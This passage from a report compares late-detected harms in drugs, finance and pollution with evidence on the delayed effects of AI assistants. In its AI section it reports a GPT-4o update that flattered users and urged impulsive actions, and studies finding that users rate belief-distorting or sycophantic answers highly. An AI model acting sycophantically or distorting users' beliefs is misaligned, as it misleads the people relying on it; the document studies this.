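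The 2004 analysis found a raised risk even among people who had taken rofecoxib for only a few months, whereas DES took decades to do harm. Rofecoxib's onset latency was therefore months, but its feedback latency was more than five years, most of which people spent arguing about what the evidence meant.

### Counting what people report

The oldest tool of pharmacovigilance is the spontaneous report, which a doctor, pharmacist or patient sends in on suspecting that a drug has caused a reaction. These reports do not give the frequency of a reaction, because nobody knows how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. Analysts therefore ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019), in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, describe the version that the Dutch monitoring centre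 uses. It sorts all reports into four groups:

| | Reports with this reaction | Reports with other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | A | B |
| All other drugs | C | D |

The reporting odds ratio is (A/B)/(C/D), or AD/BC. Its 95% confidence interval is

exp(ln(AD/BC) ± 1.96 √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D))

If the lower end of the interval is above 1, the pair counts as a signal, which someone should investigate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 200,000 reports about all other drugs. The ratio is about 4.1 and the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.4, so this is a signal. If the drug had only 50 reports and 1 mentioned liver failure, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would start at 0.56 and analysts would have to wait for more reports.

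How soon a signal appears depends on whether people know what to look for. In *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015) examined one reaction for each of six drugs in the FDA's database. Reactions already on the label at launch produced a signal within 2 to 10 months, while unlisted reactions took 18 to 44 months. The sample was small, with only six well-publicised examples, and it excluded slow-developing harms such as cancer, for which the gap could be larger. They also found that the median time for a report of liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin to reach the FDA fell from 327.5 days to 16 after the FDA issued a warning.

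The painkiller rofecoxib shows how late reports of a side effect can come when the harm is a common illness. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack doesn't usually suspect a painkiller. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's collection of side-effect reports from more than 100 countries. The first report of a heart attack that named rofecoxib as a suspect arrived in late 2003. The signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after it.

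Scholl and colleagues tested whether the timing of a reaction could help show if a drug caused it. Reactions caused by a drug should tend to follow at a characteristic interval, whereas coincidences should be spread more evenly over time. Their method compares the times from starting a drug to the reaction with the times for the same reaction under all other drugs, using the two-sample Anderson–Darling test to assess whether both sets could come from the same distribution. They applied it to 3,247 drug–reaction pairs with a median onset of at least 7 days, and treated a reaction as genuine if the drug's official product information listed it.

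The timing method found between 8% and 34% of the genuine reactions, depending on how many reports and how long an onset the researchers required. The reporting odds ratio found between 60% and 87%. The timing method did worst on some of the slowest reactions, finding between 8% and 23% of those with a median onset of 60 days or more. When either method raised a signal, it was right at least 93% of the time, but the figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the pairs were genuine to begin with. Scholl and colleagues conclude that the timing method cannot replace the odds ratio but might supplement it.

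Sixty days is also short compared with the delay in the DES case. Scholl and colleagues point out that people are less likely to connect a complaint with a drug if they took it long ago. Statistical tests cannot recover the reports that are never sent as a result.

### Searching records instead of waiting

Hospitals and general practitioners record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. In active surveillance, researchers themselves search such records for harms. Patadia and colleagues searched databases covering 30 million people in four European countries and found that a signal linking rofecoxib to heart attacks appeared in the third quarter of 2000, four years before it appeared in the spontaneous reports. Their method did not adjust for other differences between patients, and they say that getting access to the data could have taken up to another year.

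Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, went back to British general-practice records with a method that uses each patient as their own comparison. They took patients who had been prescribed rofecoxib and then had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure while it was on sale. For each patient, they compared use of the drug in the three months before the event with use in earlier three-month periods. If the drug were harmless, use should be about equally common in both, but patients were taking it in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones. This method would have raised a signal two years after launch, while a more conventional comparison between patients would have taken three years. A Danish study from 2025, which Moslemzadeh and colleagues summarise,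 found similar times of 1.5 and 3.5 years respectively.

The comparison within patients suits sudden events and drugs that people take on and off, so it would not have worked for DES. It also exaggerates the risk while a drug is becoming more popular, because use is then higher in later periods regardless of the drug's effects. This may partly explain why the estimate at two years (3.9 times the risk) was so much higher than the final one (1.8 times).

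All these researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to screen thousands of drug-harm pairs and sort the real signals from the false ones. An earlier signal would have helped only if people had acted on it, and they failed to act on the one from VIGOR. An earlier signal might still have settled the argument about naproxen, because the analysis of the European records compared people on rofecoxib with people not taking it.

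The United States has had Sentinel, a national system for searching health records, since 2008, and by 2016 it covered 178 million people. But in March 2026, Moslemzadeh and colleagues wrote that drug monitoring still relies mainly on spontaneous reports, even though more than 90% of serious reactions may never be reported. They argue that searching health records should become a routine part of drug monitoring.

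### What carries over to AI assistants

Much of this would work for the mortgage assistant. A financial regulator could calculate a reporting odds ratio by comparing complaints about the assistant's loans with complaints about all other loans, without knowing how many loans the assistant had arranged. Telling borrowers in advance which problems to watch for should bring complaints in sooner, as it did with telithromycin. Banks already record missed payments, so an investigator could search those records without waiting for complaints. The history of DES is a good reason to keep records, for several decades, of who used which assistant.

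Harms are also hard to trace to their causes in medicine. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe how a drug can appear to cause the illness that led a doctor to choose it. Doctors tend to give drugs like rofecoxib to patients who are prone to stomach bleeding, so those patients may bleed more often even if the drug does not cause the bleeding. Similarly, people who ask an assistant to keep their monthly costs down may already be short of money, and some would have missed payments with any loan.

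But a drug is a fixed substance, whereas developers often replace their assistants. A rofecoxib tablet from 1999 was the same as one from 2004, so what happened to early patients was good evidence about later ones. If developers replaced an assistant every six months, a warning that took 4.2 years would concern a version eight replacements old, and somebody would have to check whether the current version still had the fault. The dose, which a prescription states for a drug, is also harder to define for an assistant. Two borrowers who use the same assistant on the same day may get different advice because they phrased their requests differently.

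Value-inference errors are harder to detect because the same outcome can harm one person and suit another. Nobody wants a heart attack, so researchers can measure that harm by counting heart attacks. But suppose 200 in every 1,000 borrowers would choose a risky loan whose payments start low and rise later. Human brokers arrange these loans for those 200, while the assistant arranges 200 for the wrong people. An investigator who compared only the totals would find no difference, although the assistant had misjudged 400 borrowers. The 200 who got a loan they would have refused might eventually complain, but the 200 who never got one they would have chosen probably wouldn't, because they don't know what they missed.

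Drugs can also affect people differently, and an average can hide this. Hammad and colleagues recommend checking whether the risk varies with factors such as sex, age or other illnesses. This is possible because medical records usually include that information. A loan file, however, won't show how much the borrower feared losing their home unless someone asked at the time.

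## Financial products and pollution: when discovery comes too late to undo the harm

Once people have traced a harm to its cause, they still have to respond to it and repair what they can. A drug regulator can stop sales of a drug but cannot undo the heart attacks it caused. Financial losses seem easier to repair, because a firm can pay them back with interest, even decades later. Two British compensation efforts show how well repayment works. Damage from pollution is much harder to repair, because it can continue for decades after the polluting stops.

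### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments for a time after redundancy or illness. British lenders sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010, according to *Payment protection insurance explained*, from the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Many buyers didn't need the cover, and some didn't know they were paying for it. Others were ineligible to claim because of their circumstances, but had little reason to find out until they lost a job or fell ill.

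The timeline in Citizens Advice's *Banks ‘paying the price’ for PPI scandal* (2015) starts in 1995, when the charity first published evidence of mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI). In 2003 it found that fewer than a quarter of its debt clients with PPI could make a claim. In 2005 it sent the authorities a "super-complaint", which prompted a study of the market. The banks lost a court challenge, and the first compensation payments came in 2011, 16 years after the charity's first warning.

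The Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, knew about the problem for much of this period. The FCA's *History of payment protection insurance (PPI) regulation* lists reviews in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2008, some using researchers who posed as customers. All of them found poor practice. From 2005 to 2010 the authority fined 24 firms £13 million in total. Firms later paid customers £38.3 billion, nearly 3,000 times as much. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) concludes that many firms seem to have expected to earn more from mis-selling than it would cost them. Holding back part of a seller's payment until results are known is one way to change that calculation. The Financial Services Authority later admitted that stronger action sooner could have limited the problem.

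Compensation took years. Annual payments peaked at £6.3 billion in 2012 and were still £4.4 billion in 2019, according to the FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, roughly tripled its staff, but in November 2015 it still had 39,300 PPI cases more than two years old. Complaining was free, yet many people paid a claims company to do it for them. The National Audit Office estimates that these companies took between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the £22.2 billion that firms had paid out by then, although a different assumption about how many people used them lowers the estimate to about £2.5 billion.

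The complaints also gave a misleading picture of current sales. In 2014, mis-selling accounted for 59% of complaints to financial firms, up from 25% in 2010, even though PPI sales had largely ended by then. Anyone watching only that number would have thought sellers' behavior was getting worse. Missed payments would likewise continue after the mortgage assistant was fixed.

Nobody knows how many people missed out. The FCA reported that firms received 32.4 million complaints and paid compensation in more than 80% of those where the person had held a policy. Tens of millions of policies drew no complaint, though some of these suited their buyers. People had to realise they had a claim and then pursue it. Among those who were unhappy with a firm's reply but took it no further, a third thought that going further would achieve nothing and a quarter thought it would be too stressful. The FCA stopped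 most new complaints to firms after 29 August 2019, following a two-year publicity campaign. One person complained to the Complaints Commissioner (2021), who reviews complaints about the FCA, that the regulator should have done more to alert customers who had moved abroad. Late claimants could still go to court, as the FCA's *PPI complaints* (2023) points out, but suing costs money and may fail.

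### Car loans with hidden commission

PPI customers could at least read their policies, but many British car buyers had less information about their loans. The dealer who arranged the loan could set the interest rate and earned more commission for a higher rate. The FCA banned this arrangement in January 2021, according to the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. A borrower who wasn't told about the arrangement would not have known to look for a cheaper loan. The mortgage borrower whose assistant silently dropped a credit union's offer is in much the same position.

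The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) sets out a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. It covers undisclosed arrangements of this kind, very high commissions and exclusive ties between dealers and lenders. About 12.1 million agreements qualify, with an average payout of £830 each.

Nobody can look up the rate that a borrower would have got from an honest dealer, so the FCA estimates it. For loans made since April 2014, it assumes a rate 17% lower than the one the borrower paid, such as 8.3% instead of 10%. For earlier loans, it assumes a rate 21% lower. Most people are due the average of the commission and their estimated loss from paying the higher rate, plus interest. The method avoids 12.1 million separate investigations, but it only works because practically every borrower would have preferred the lower rate.

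Lenders would pay £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in other costs, according to the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026). Those other costs come to about 21p for every pound that reaches a customer. Settling the same cases without a scheme would cost lenders £6 billion more. These figures assume that only 75% of eligible people claim, even though lenders must contact those who are probably owed money. If the remaining 25% are owed the average amount, they will miss out on about £2.5 billion in total.

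So far the scheme has mainly produced litigation. Three lenders and a consumer group challenged it in the Upper Tribunal, which suspended parts of it in July 2026. Lenders don't have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*. The hearing is due to start on 16 February 2027. On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when it calculated the 17%. According to *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026), the FCA expects the correction to change the average payment by less than £10, but it asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers.

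If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, payments should begin in 2027. The FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* warns that a redesigned scheme could delay them until 2028 or later. Either way, someone who took out a loan in April 2007 will have waited about 20 years, and some borrowers from that time will have died.

### American mortgages with low starting rates

Loans much like the one the mortgage assistant chose were common in the United States before the financial crisis of 2008. Lenders sold many of them to people with poor credit as "2/28" loans. The rate was fixed for two years, then followed market rates plus a large margin for the other 28. Many borrowers expected to switch to another loan before the rate went up, which was realistic while house prices were rising. After prices began to fall in 2006, many owed more than their home was worth, and few lenders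 would give them a new loan. Their reversal window had closed at a time they could not have predicted from the contract.

The economists Christopher Mayer, Karen Pence and Shane Sherlund found in *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults* (2009) that falling house prices and lax lending standards mattered more than low introductory rates, which were not a significant cause of defaults up to mid-2008. Many borrowers were in trouble before their rate changed. An assistant's developer who planned to check on borrowers when their payments rose would have been too late for many of them, and would have blamed the wrong feature of the loan for the rest.

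Redress was much more limited than in Britain. In 2012 five large mortgage companies reached a settlement worth about 25 billion dollars with the federal government and 49 states. People who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011 could claim cash, and those who did received roughly 1,480 dollars each, which was not enough to get their homes back. The settlement covered improper handling of loans and foreclosures, but not whether borrowers had been given the wrong loan in the first place.

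### Pollution that outlasts its cause

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders used for insulation and fireproofing. Breathing in the fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically 30 to 50 years later. British imports fell sharply after the 1970s, but deaths from mesothelioma kept rising for decades and reached about 2,500 a year in the 2010s. Most of those who died had inhaled the fibres long before Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Much of the asbestos is still in buildings, where drilling into it can release fibres that cause cancer decades later.

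The ban on leaded petrol worked faster. Lead leaves the blood within months, and average levels in American children have fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s. But bones hold lead for decades, and soil near busy roads holds it even longer. Children whose brains had already been damaged by lead did not recover what they had lost after the ban.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They break down very slowly, and a simple equation shows why that matters:

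S'(t) = E − S(t)/τ

S is the amount in the atmosphere, E is the amount people release each year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, which is roughly 100 years for CFC-12, one of the main types. After 50 years of steady releases, the atmosphere holds about 39 years' worth. Natural processes then remove 39% as much each year as people release, so people would have to cut releases by 61% just to stop the stock from growing. If they stopped completely, 37% of the stock would remain a century later.

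Governments agreed to phase out these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the agreement is working. But no one can recall the gas already in the stratosphere, and the World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment projects that the ozone layer over Antarctica will not return to its 1980 condition until about 2066. The mortgage assistant's 360,000 households whose payments have not yet risen are also a stock, but someone can still warn them.

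### Warnings that people did not act on

It is tempting to blame these delays on slow science. The dates suggest otherwise.

| Case | Early warning | Decisive response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | 1995: a charity's report | 2011: compensation begins | 16 years |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898: a factory inspector's report | 1999: ban on the last type | 101 years |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1925: doctors at a government conference | 1996: ban for road vehicles, after cuts from the 1970s | 71 years |
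| CFCs | 1974: a study by two chemists | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two volumes of such histories. The first, in 2001, covered 14 hazards, drew 12 lessons and found that decision-makers had often ignored clear evidence. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added further cases, including leaded petrol. Some doctors objected to leaded petrol within a few years of its launch, although Wentworth presents it as a harm that testing could not have caught in time. The doctors knew that lead was a poison and that cars would spread it along every street, though they could not have known about its subtle effects on children's intelligence.

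Better detection would have done little for these people, because somebody had already noticed the harm. The argument was over whether the evidence was good enough and who would pay for acting on it. Trials of rofecoxib led to the same kind of argument, and a developer could face it too if early complaints about an assistant pointed to a fault in its most popular feature.

The agency mostly chose hazards that turned out to be real for its histories, so the people who raised the alarm look wise and those who waited look foolish. It acknowledged that warnings that came to nothing were missing, and for the second volume Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined more than 80 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They found only four in which a government had clearly acted on a danger that wasn't there, including the American mass vaccination against swine flu in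 1976. In most of the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or no regulator had acted.

This is a useful reply to those critics, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The cases came from lists of alleged mistakes, and nobody knows how many warnings there were in total. Counting an unsettled case as "not a false alarm" also favours the people who issued the warning. Hansen was also on the volume's editorial team, so this wasn't an outside audit. The same volume has a chapter on early warnings about mobile phones and brain tumours, but a large review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

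In these histories, waiting for certainty was sometimes disastrous, and the delay often came after the first credible warning. They don't show what share of complaints a developer should act on, because that depends on how much would be lost by acting. If a warning may be wrong, little is lost when a developer pauses one feature of an assistant for a month, but much more is lost when it withdraws a useful product for years.

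### When the right to compensation expires

Legal claims have time limits because witnesses forget, firms throw away records, and insurers need to know what they owe. In England, people normally have six years from the breach to sue over a broken contract. Such a limit, called a limitation period, can run out before the victim knows anything is wrong. In *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), the House of Lords held that steelworkers with a dust disease had lost their right to sue before they could have discovered they were ill. The judges thought the result unjust, and Parliament changed the law the same year.

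Someone with a personal injury in England now has three years to sue from the date when they knew, or should have known, about the injury and its likely cause. American lawyers call this the discovery rule. English law applies a similar rule to hidden financial losses caused by negligence, but adds a long-stop, which ends the right to sue 15 years after the negligent act even if the victim has not discovered the loss. Many American states have comparable cut-offs, called statutes of repose. If negligent advice led someone into a poor pension plan at 35, a claim of this type would expire when they were 50, probably before they had looked closely at their retirement income.

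Concealment can extend the deadline for suing. In *Canada Square v Potter* (2023), a borrower had bought payment protection insurance in 2006 without learning that more than 95% of the price was commission, and sued in 2018. The UK Supreme Court allowed the claim because the lender had deliberately kept the commission from her. A similar rule might apply to an assistant that hides an offer, but not to one that merely misjudges what someone wants, since that involves no concealment.

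Under American law, if a lender fails to make certain disclosures when someone refinances their home, the borrower has at most three years to cancel the loan. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Beach v. Ocwen* (1998) that the right then ends completely. If the loan's payments jumped in month 37, the borrower would lose the right just as they noticed the problem.

Courts have also sometimes relaxed the requirement to trace a harm to its exact source. Women whose mothers had taken the hormone DES usually couldn't tell which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market and divided the damages by market share. A similar rule might help a person who had used several assistants and no longer had the records. They would still have to show that somebody had breached a duty,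 and a reasonable guess about what a borrower wanted may not be a breach.

### What is left to do about an assistant's choice

If an assistant has overpaid for something, the car-loan scheme is a fair guide. Its developer could work out roughly what each customer lost and pay it back. If the developer has kept its logs, it should also be able to find people more easily than the PPI lenders could. It could send payments to everyone affected without waiting for complaints, which would reach the people who think complaining is pointless.

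Money works less well when the assistant has misjudged what someone values. In the mortgage example, by the end of month 36 the borrower has paid about $10,400 less than on the steady 5% loan and owes the bank about $4,500 less. From then on, payments are about $422 a month higher than on the steady loan, so the total paid doesn't overtake the steady loan's until month 61. If the borrower loses the house in month 50, a formula that compares payments would show that the assistant had saved them money, and would award nothing for the loss of the house, which they most wanted to keep.

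The better remedy is to reverse the choice while that is still possible. A borrower who can switch to the steady loan in month 30 comes out ahead, as long as the fees are modest and rates haven't risen much. But the American experience suggests that falling house prices can remove this option for a whole neighbourhood at once, well before the date everyone is watching. An assistant that relied on switching later would need to keep checking whether another lender would still accept the borrower, and warn them as soon as that became doubtful.

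Some of an assistant's choices are more like releasing a gas, in that stopping later doesn't undo the harm. Suppose an assistant includes its principal's medical history in an application, and the recipient passes the file on to other companies. The principal can tell the assistant never to do this again, and a corrigible assistant will obey, but those companies will still have their copies. The principal may only learn this years later, when an insurer denies them coverage.

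## What is known about the later effects of AI assistants

AI assistants have been in wide use only since late 2022, whereas regulators have had decades to count the late harms of medicines, loans and asbestos. Most studies of assistants follow people for a few weeks, and a handful for about a year. The most useful studies record both what people thought of an assistant's help when they got it and what happened afterwards.

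### A faulty update that lasted five days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model available in its ChatGPT assistant. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

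OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

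The correction was quick, with a total feedback delay of about five days. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

It was this short because anyone could see the fault in the answers themselves. Nobody had to wait to learn whether a person who quit a job with the model's encouragement came to regret it. Neither statement gives figures for what users did on the model's advice. If the update had instead made the model recommend loans with low early payments slightly too often, people reading its answers might have noticed nothing.

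### Ratings given during the conversation

OpenAI published no data on how the update's ratings compared with its effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a comparison for Claude. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a user's value judgements could be distorted if they let Claude decide who is right in a quarrel, and their actions if they send a partner a message written by Claude that doesn't reflect what they care about. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, came up in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

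Sharma and colleagues then took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion were rated thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics.

When the classifiers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, and most of these users seemed to go on believing them. When the classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs, ratings were well below average. People who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote things like "I regretted it instantly".

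The classifiers often used regret as one of the signs for finding these cases, so low ratings are partly built into the result. The ratings therefore do not establish that people rate an assistant accurately once they have seen the consequences. The cases would not include someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately and could not follow anyone from one to the next.

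They also tested whether such ratings push a model toward distorting answers. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the assistant to score well on it. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited distorting answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that Anthropic's standard preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way did little to raise or lower how often they supported the distortion.

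High ratings are not always a mistake. According to the same paper, some people may really want to hand over a decision, and would still say so a year later.

### Asking again after people have acted

The simplest way to measure the gap between immediate and later ratings is to ask the same person twice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, which warned that immediate ratings can mislead, introduced a browser extension that asks for ratings just after a conversation and again when it detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations both times. Their trust in the answers changed, mostly downwards (p = 0.045), which they attributed to checking other sources or going back over their options.

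This study measures the difference between immediate and hindsight ratings more directly than any other here, but it is tiny. Several conversations from one person are not independent evidence. The extension also asked for six ratings. If nothing had changed and the six were independent, the chance of at least one showing a statistically significant change at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

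A larger trial, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), compared a chatbot that helps people set goals with a written questionnaire and a control condition, with about 320 people in total. At first, people were more willing to recommend the chatbot than the control, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later the difference was 0.32. Chatbot users also felt more accountable for their goals at first, but after two weeks they no longer differed on this from people who had filled in the questionnaire. A developer who relied on the early ratings would have chosen an option that did help, but would have overestimated how much people would value it later.

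### Two to four weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

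Of those who had discussed a problem with a chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and the measure of stakes included how hard an action would be to reverse. Caution about irreversible choices therefore seems unlikely to protect people from bad advice.

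People who talked about a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than those who had not. But people who followed suggestions about hobbies said the same, so these ratings are weak evidence about the quality of advice on personal problems.

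The trial found no sign of harm from the advice. In every group, roughly 6–8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety. But the control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how AI advice compares with a friend's advice or with none. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out answers that their software flagged as harmful. And if severe distortions are as rare as they were in the Claude conversations, 2,302 single conversations would contain about two, so the trial could measure the average effect and still miss a rare harm.

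In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

After each conversation, users of the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one. They also found it more helpful and were more determined to act on its advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others, and the groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility (willingness to accept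 that one may be wrong) or in how well people felt that others understood them.

The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory rather than as a main outcome. It is still the clearest randomised evidence that immediate ratings and later results can differ in direction. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

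Other trials of this length found no difference. *Tailored to you* (2026), which is unusual in measuring regret, found that people whose chatbot used a survey or its memory to personalise answers regretted what they had shared and decided about as much as the control group did. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because unhappy people used it more.

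In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants. They assigned participants to stop for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the websites with a browser extension. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and that group saw others in person more often. General well-being and time spent working did not change measurably.

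Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. These last two differences had not appeared when the ban ended, so the researchers would have missed them if they had stopped measuring then. Loneliness also fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, but hours of daily use made no difference. A harm that builds up slowly could produce this pattern, but long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

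The finding is uncertain because participants knew which group they were in, 86% of the 14-day group finished the experiment compared with 74% of the one-day group, and only about 440 people answered the last survey. If the effect is real, ratings of individual answers would not have revealed it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning a relative can rate the recipe accurately without thinking about the call they didn't make.

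### About a year later

None of the year-long studies described here randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for the year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered again. Heavy use at the start was not directly linked to well-being a year later.

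Intensive early use had a small indirect link to lower well-being. People who used the service intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, and those using it intensively by then had slightly lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations implies that a person whose early use was one standard deviation above average would score 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being by this route. Heavier users also spent less time with people face to face, which might explain their lower well-being.

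But Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. A person who became lonely during the year might have turned to the chatbot because of it. Also, 63% of the original group did not return, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. Heavier users and happier people were both less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this, but only for the differences they had measured.

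Another study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Using chatbots more for social purposes predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure did, however, go on to use chatbots more.

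The third study began as a five-week experiment. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to an AI about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to their assistant, but neither group became measurably more dependent on AI. A year later, in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the same people about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life.

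People who, at the end of the five weeks, reported stronger motives for using AI had more problematic use a year later. This was true even of practical motives such as learning. Using AI to manage feelings explained most of the link, and how often people used it explained much less. But the researchers measured problematic use only at the end of that year, so they can't show that it had grown.

The longest follow-up is two years. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study led by Aalto University in Finland. The study suggests that AI companions comfort people at first but can later draw them away from important human relationships.

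All four studies are mainly about emotional or social use. They provide little evidence about how a choice of pension or school is likely to turn out for someone who relied on an assistant to make it.

### Whether people lose the skill to notice mistakes

To correct an assistant, users must also remain able to judge its work. Someone who has spent ten years letting an assistant compare loans may no longer notice that a contract leaves out the interest rate after month 36.

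The best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Researchers can count what doctors find without this software, though it isn't an assistant that acts for someone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a change in the patients or the season could also have caused the drop.

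Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. This final rate was not significantly different from their first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study's result reassuring.

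The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a growth after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The two studies counted slightly different things, but a 15 or 20% fall in the odds would fit both intervals.

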